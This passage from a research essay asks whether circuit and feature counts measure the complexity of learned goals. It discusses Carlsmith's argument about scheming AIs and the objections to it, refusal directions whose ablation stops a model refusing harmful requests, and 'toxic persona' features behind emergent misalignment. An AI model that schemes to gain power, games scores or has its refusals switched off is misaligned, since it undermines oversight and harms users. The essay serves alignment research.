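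The correct and incorrect answers also belong to different questions, so the graphs may differ because the questions the model gets right are easier. The team's explanation is that wrong answers come from matching the surface of the retrieved text without first processing the question, and an intervention gives this some support. They strengthened attention among the question's tokens in the early layers, weakened early attention to the retrieved text and strengthened the question's later influence on the answer. Accuracy on 667 questions with distracting passages rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This suggests that processing the question more thoroughly helps, but it doesn't show that a higher density makes answers correct.

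### What a higher count could mean

One graph may have more active parts than another because the task is harder, because the solution is better, or because the model spreads the same solution over more parts. The evidence above includes cases that fit each explanation. In jacob_drori's experiments, the nonsense task needed more nodes than pronoun matching, as we would expect of an arbitrary rule. Correct answers to retrieval questions had longer and denser paths, which is consistent with better solutions using more parts. In grokking, though, the better solution used fewer neurons.

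These results are easier to reconcile if a count measures how much machinery a network uses. Memorising uses a lot of machinery and generalises badly, while matching a question to a similar sentence uses little and also fails. A good solution can therefore have a higher or lower count than a bad one, and we can't identify a solution from its count unless we already know what the alternatives are.

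To separate task difficulty from the quality of the solution, we need to hold one of them fixed. Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic problems would suit this because they contain 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators, which gives a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the network. The model's accuracy falls from 95% with three operators to 53% with ten. Comparing graph sizes across these groups for correct answers only, at the same text length and replacement score, would test whether the count rises with task difficulty. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to problems with the same number of operators would test whether it tracks the quality of the solution.

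To detect spreading, we can measure how evenly the nodes share influence on the output. If $p_i$ is node $i$'s share and the shares add up to 1, then $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ gives an effective number of nodes. If 40 nodes have equal shares, it is 40. If one node has 61% of the influence and the other 39 have 1% each, it is about 2.7, although the node count is still 40. A larger model's bigger circuit for the same algorithm might have many nodes with similar roles and similar shares. Both numbers would then be high, so to detect the duplication we would also have to check whether the nodes do the same job.

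## What can the counts say about a learned goal?

Some arguments about the risks of AI assume that training tends to produce simple goals, and that some of the simplest goals are unintended. If circuit size or active feature counts measured how complex a goal is, we could use them to test those arguments. But goals are harder to locate inside a network than the circuits for tasks like subject-verb agreement, and one goal can have two very different counts.

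### The simplicity argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, because power helps with almost any long-term goal and developers may retrain a model that scores badly. A model that scores well without scheming needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions helpfully and honestly. If training favours simple goals, the simplest goal that scores well is more likely to belong to a schemer, because many more goals can motivate scheming.

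Carlsmith discusses a toy account from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that treats a model's complexity as the sum of three parts: its knowledge of the world, its procedure for choosing actions, and its goal. Schemers and non-schemers share the first two, so only the goal can make one simpler than the other.

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "simple". One is how short the program would be if we rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The other, which he calls parameter simplicity, is roughly how few parameters (weights) the network uses to encode the algorithm. He mostly uses parameter simplicity, because it doesn't require choosing a programming language and because a network has a limited number of parameters. Among the counts covered so far, Gao and colleagues' edge counts for weight-sparse models come closest to parameter simplicity, since each edge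 is one weight, while a node in an ordinary model can involve thousands.

Carlsmith thinks the most convincing reason to expect a preference for parameter simplicity is that a simpler mechanism leaves parameters free for other things that raise the model's score. He also mentions evidence that random weights tend to give simple functions, but says he hasn't looked into it in depth. That bias may be useful because patterns in the world tend to be simple, though he points out that this explanation applies less well to goals, since there is no true goal for the model to discover.

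### How large is the advantage?

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999, about a millionth of the model.

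Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty, reward and the rest of its situation. So the relevant difference is only in the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Researchers often picture this as a pointer, a short instruction to pursue whatever an existing concept refers to. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal saves at most about 50 parameters compared with a typical one, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

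Pointers could still differ in length. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts in which the intended goal is number 12,634, seeking reward is number 35,364, and a goal suitable for a schemer is somewhere in the first 100. Specifying these positions takes 14, 16 and at most 7 bits, so the schemer's pointer is at least 7 bits shorter than the one for the intended goal and at least 9 bits shorter than the one for seeking reward. He doubts that we should rely on this picture, but thinks it is probably the best form of the argument.

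Whether a few bits matter depends on how training selects between goals. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters, freeing 50 out of a trillion is negligible. If instead each extra bit makes a goal half as likely, a goal that is 7 bits simpler is 128 times as likely, and one that is 50 bits simpler is about $10^{15}$ times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way. Valle Pérez and colleagues' bound has this exponential form, but it is only an upper limit.

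Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the differences "may be quite small". Schemers may also need extra parameters to work out when to behave and when to defect, which could easily outweigh a saving of 50 parameters. He is also sceptical of the prediction that, under very strong selection for simplicity, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with the goal "maximise hydrogen" if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal.

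### Objections to the argument

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that "simple" is ambiguous. If a simple goal is one with a short description in a language that gives short names to likely things, then calling a goal simple only repeats the claim that it is likely. We would need independent evidence about what training favours, and they think the existing evidence points away from scheming. For example, they say that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

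They also dispute a related argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. By the same reasoning, networks should memorise their training data, because far more of the functions that fit the data fail elsewhere than generalise, but networks usually generalise.

In the comments on their post, defenders replied that the argument they had in mind weights goals by complexity instead of counting them equally. For example, among programs 100 bits long, a rule that takes 20 bits leaves 80 bits free for irrelevant material, so $2^{80}$ programs implement it. A rule that takes 30 bits has only $2^{70}$, about a thousandth as many. Counting programs therefore favours short rules, including rules that generalise. One commenter who defended this version conceded that it assumes the model has a world model and a separate place for a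 goal, and that it requires guessing how the model represents the world.

Belrose and Pope reject the assumption that a network's goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it. They expect networks to learn many habits that different situations trigger, which people may then summarise as a goal. They argue that a separate goal is inefficient because the machinery has to stay general enough to serve other goals. They also argue that an explicit internal objective may not describe what a system does. Their example is a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. We would learn little about the system's behaviour from the size of the classifier.

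Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why these questions are hard to settle from behaviour. Several kinds of motivation can score equally well in training, including seeking reward, scheming, and a patchwork of narrow motivations that each apply in some situations. Which of them a model learns therefore depends partly on factors other than the score. A measure of complexity would be useful here if it measured the kind of complexity that affects which mechanisms training produces.

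### Total and added counts

Carlsmith separates the parameters needed to aim at something from those needed to achieve it. Aiming may take only a pointer, while achieving it takes all the knowledge and planning that the model uses along the way. This gives two counts. Let $P_g$ be the set of parts that a model needs to pursue a goal $g$, and let $K$ be the parts it already has for other purposes. Then

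$$\text{total count} = |P_g|, \qquad \text{added count} = |P_g \setminus K|$$

where $P_g \setminus K$ means the parts in $P_g$ that are not in $K$.

In an invented example, an agent that moves through a maze already has 142 parts. Of these, 40 represent the map, 30 plan routes, 12 recognise coins and 60 predict the score that the game will record. We train one copy to collect coins and another to maximise the recorded score. Making the agent pursue the score takes two new parts because the score predictor already produces a single number, whereas making it pursue coins takes six because it represents several kinds of coin separately and must pursue them all.

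| Parts | Collect coins | Maximise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 40 | 40 |
| Route planning | 30 | 30 |
| Recognising coins | 12 | 0 |
| Predicting the score | 0 | 60 |
| Pointer to the goal | 6 | 2 |
| **Total count** | **88** | **132** |
| **Added count** | **6** | **2** |
| Added count if the agent had known only the map and routes | 18 | 62 |

Collecting coins is simpler by the total count, but maximising the score is simpler by the added count. The simplicity argument is about the added count, because both copies keep all 142 original parts. A circuit search on the agent's behaviour would estimate the total count, so using circuit size to predict which goal training produces would give the wrong answer here, even if training did tend to produce simple goals and the search were perfect.

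The last row shows that the added count depends on what the agent knew when it acquired the goal. An agent that didn't yet understand scoring would also have to learn to predict the score, and collecting coins would again be simpler. A theory that training tends to produce goals with low added counts therefore has to specify when in training the goal forms.

### Measuring the added count

Comparing the activations of the two trained copies on the same maze would not isolate the pointer. The copies take different routes, so many route-planning parts that training never altered also have different activations. Comparing one copy before and after training has the same problem.

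Restoring weights would work better. Starting from the trained copy, we would return as many parts as possible to their earlier weights while the agent still pursued its new goal. The added count would be the number of parts that had to keep their new weights. Restoring the route planner would change nothing, because its weights never changed, but restoring the pointer would remove the goal. Real training changes almost every weight slightly, and a search over which parts to restore can find a combination that works by chance, as mask searches for circuits can. The count would again be an upper bound.

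The added count could also help settle the dispute over whether goals are separate parts of a model. If a model has one pointer to its goal, the added count should stay roughly level as we test the model in more kinds of situation. If it has a collection of habits instead, the added count should grow with each new kind of situation. The test would need units that don't depend on a dictionary, such as neurons.

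### Refusal has a simple switch

Researchers have looked for the components behind several behaviours that resemble goals, or at least broad dispositions, and refusing harmful requests is the most studied. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a chat model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones, which gives one direction in the residual stream. Removing this direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, so refusal has a count of one by this measure.

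Later work shows that this count describes how to control refusal but leaves out much of its structure. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included declining to help with a crime, declining a request that is missing information, and declining a task the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them to the model had nearly the same effect, making it refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model isn't human.

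Switching refusal off was harder. In Gemma, a direction computed from any one kind of refusal stopped at most 14% of the model's refusals on a mixed set of harmful prompts, while a direction computed from all 11 kinds stopped 81%. The gap was smaller in the other two models, and in Qwen a direction from one kind of refusal stopped 74%. The number of directions that control a behaviour therefore depends on whether we are trying to cause or prevent it.

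Joad and colleagues also used SAEs to find the features behind each kind of refusal, keeping the ten whose firing rate differed most between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. With 11 kinds of refusal, the total could range from 10 features, if every kind uses the same ones, to 110, if none overlap. They found a small core of features that many kinds share and a longer tail specific to one or a few, which is somewhere between a single pointer and a patchwork.

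Joad and colleagues chose the limit of ten features because steering worked best near that number, not as an estimate of how many features take part. They also read the features at only one token, just before the model begins to answer or refuse. The features therefore omit most of what the model does earlier in the prompt to recognise a harmful request, and everything it does afterwards to write the refusal.

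### Persona features

In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, a disposition that looks more like an unintended goal. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can make it malicious on unrelated questions. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

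Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured how much each feature's average activation over 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 candidates. They then steered the model with each candidate and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding one of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

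This fits the idea of a pointer well. If the model learned the persona before fine-tuning, fine-tuning only had to strengthen it, and naming one feature out of 2.1 million takes 21 bits. Two further results from Wang and colleagues support this reading. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, also produced emergent misalignment, and they suggest that misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model may already represent it. Further fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from a model that had learned to write insecure code.

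Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such features might come from. They found related features in four open-weight models, and steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. When they searched a million web documents from a pre-training corpus for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A model could have learned the persona from such stories before fine-tuning.

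Ten features is still a poor estimate of the added count. The number depends on how strictly Wang and colleagues filtered the candidates. They also ranked features only by how much their activation rose. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning also suppresses features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, and this ranking would miss those. The SAE covered one layer, and a feature whose activation rose may be responding to a change that fine-tuning made elsewhere.

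Ten features is even further from the total count. To suggest a Ponzi scheme, the model has to know what one is, and an aligned model uses much of the same knowledge to warn people about such schemes. The persona feature affects whether the model uses that knowledge to harm or to help. It is also unclear whether a persona is a goal. The misalignment score covers malicious intent and promotion of illegal or unethical acts in answers to test prompts, not whether the model pursues one aim over many steps.

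### Parts that carry out a behaviour

The refusal direction and the persona feature act like switches. We can test whether a part is a switch by ablating it and then explicitly asking for the behaviour. If the model can still produce it, the part only helped decide whether to do so; otherwise, the part helps carry it out.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found groups of neurons that mostly carry out small operations. They scored neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, grouped neurons that often mattered together, and tested each group by ablation on new prompts. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The model's predictions changed very little when the researchers kept these six neurons, plus four that matter on most prompts, and ablated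 the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers. The median KL divergence was 0.053, compared with 4.99 when they ablated only the six. Other groups had 8 neurons for addition and 42 for multiplication.

Even six may be more than this behaviour needs. Ablating any one of them had almost no effect, and two were enough to nearly match the performance of all six. These counts also cover only the layers tested, while the rest of the model ran normally.

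Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues sorted the groups into eight classes. The two largest were common phrases (42%) and the suppression of particular words (20%). None of the classes concerns goals, personas or planning.

This is weak evidence that goals lack small neuron groups. The prompts came mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, where a model is unlikely to pursue any goal beyond predicting the next word. The method also analyses only the last token of each prompt, while pursuing a goal usually takes many tokens. Shilov and colleagues speculate that small groups form for frequent operations that need precise answers. If they are right, a goal that slightly affects many decisions might not have a small group, even if it has a short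 pointer.

### Comparing two rival goals

None of these studies compares the counts of two goals that training could equally well have produced. Such a comparison would need goals that people planted on purpose, so that we know which goal each model has. A possible experiment has three stages:

- **Plant the goals.** Take one starting model and train separate copies on two goals that recommend the same actions on most tasks, such as writing code that does what the user wants and writing code that gets the highest test score. Include enough tasks where the goals conflict to teach each copy its own goal, and check the result on new conflicts.
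- **Measure both counts.** Find the total count by searching for a circuit in each copy, using the same units and search method and matching the faithfulness. Find the added count by restoring weights to their starting values.
- **Let training choose.** Train many new copies using only tasks where the two goals agree, then test which goal each copy has adopted.

The last stage is necessary because the first two could show only that one goal has a lower count, not whether training is more likely to produce that goal. Repeating the experiment with many pairs of goals would show whether either count predicts which goal training produces. With 20 independent pairs, a count with no predictive value would match the more common outcome in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time.

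A fourth stage could separate the two counts. Before the ambiguous training, we would teach some copies about the scoring system through ordinary text, without rewarding them for pursuing a high score. This should lower the score goal's added count and leave its total count roughly unchanged. If more of these copies then adopted the score goal, that would suggest training responds to the added count. A control group would need to read equally vivid text about users' wishes, because Carlsmith notes that ideas prominent in training may be easier to turn into goals for reasons unrelated to their size.
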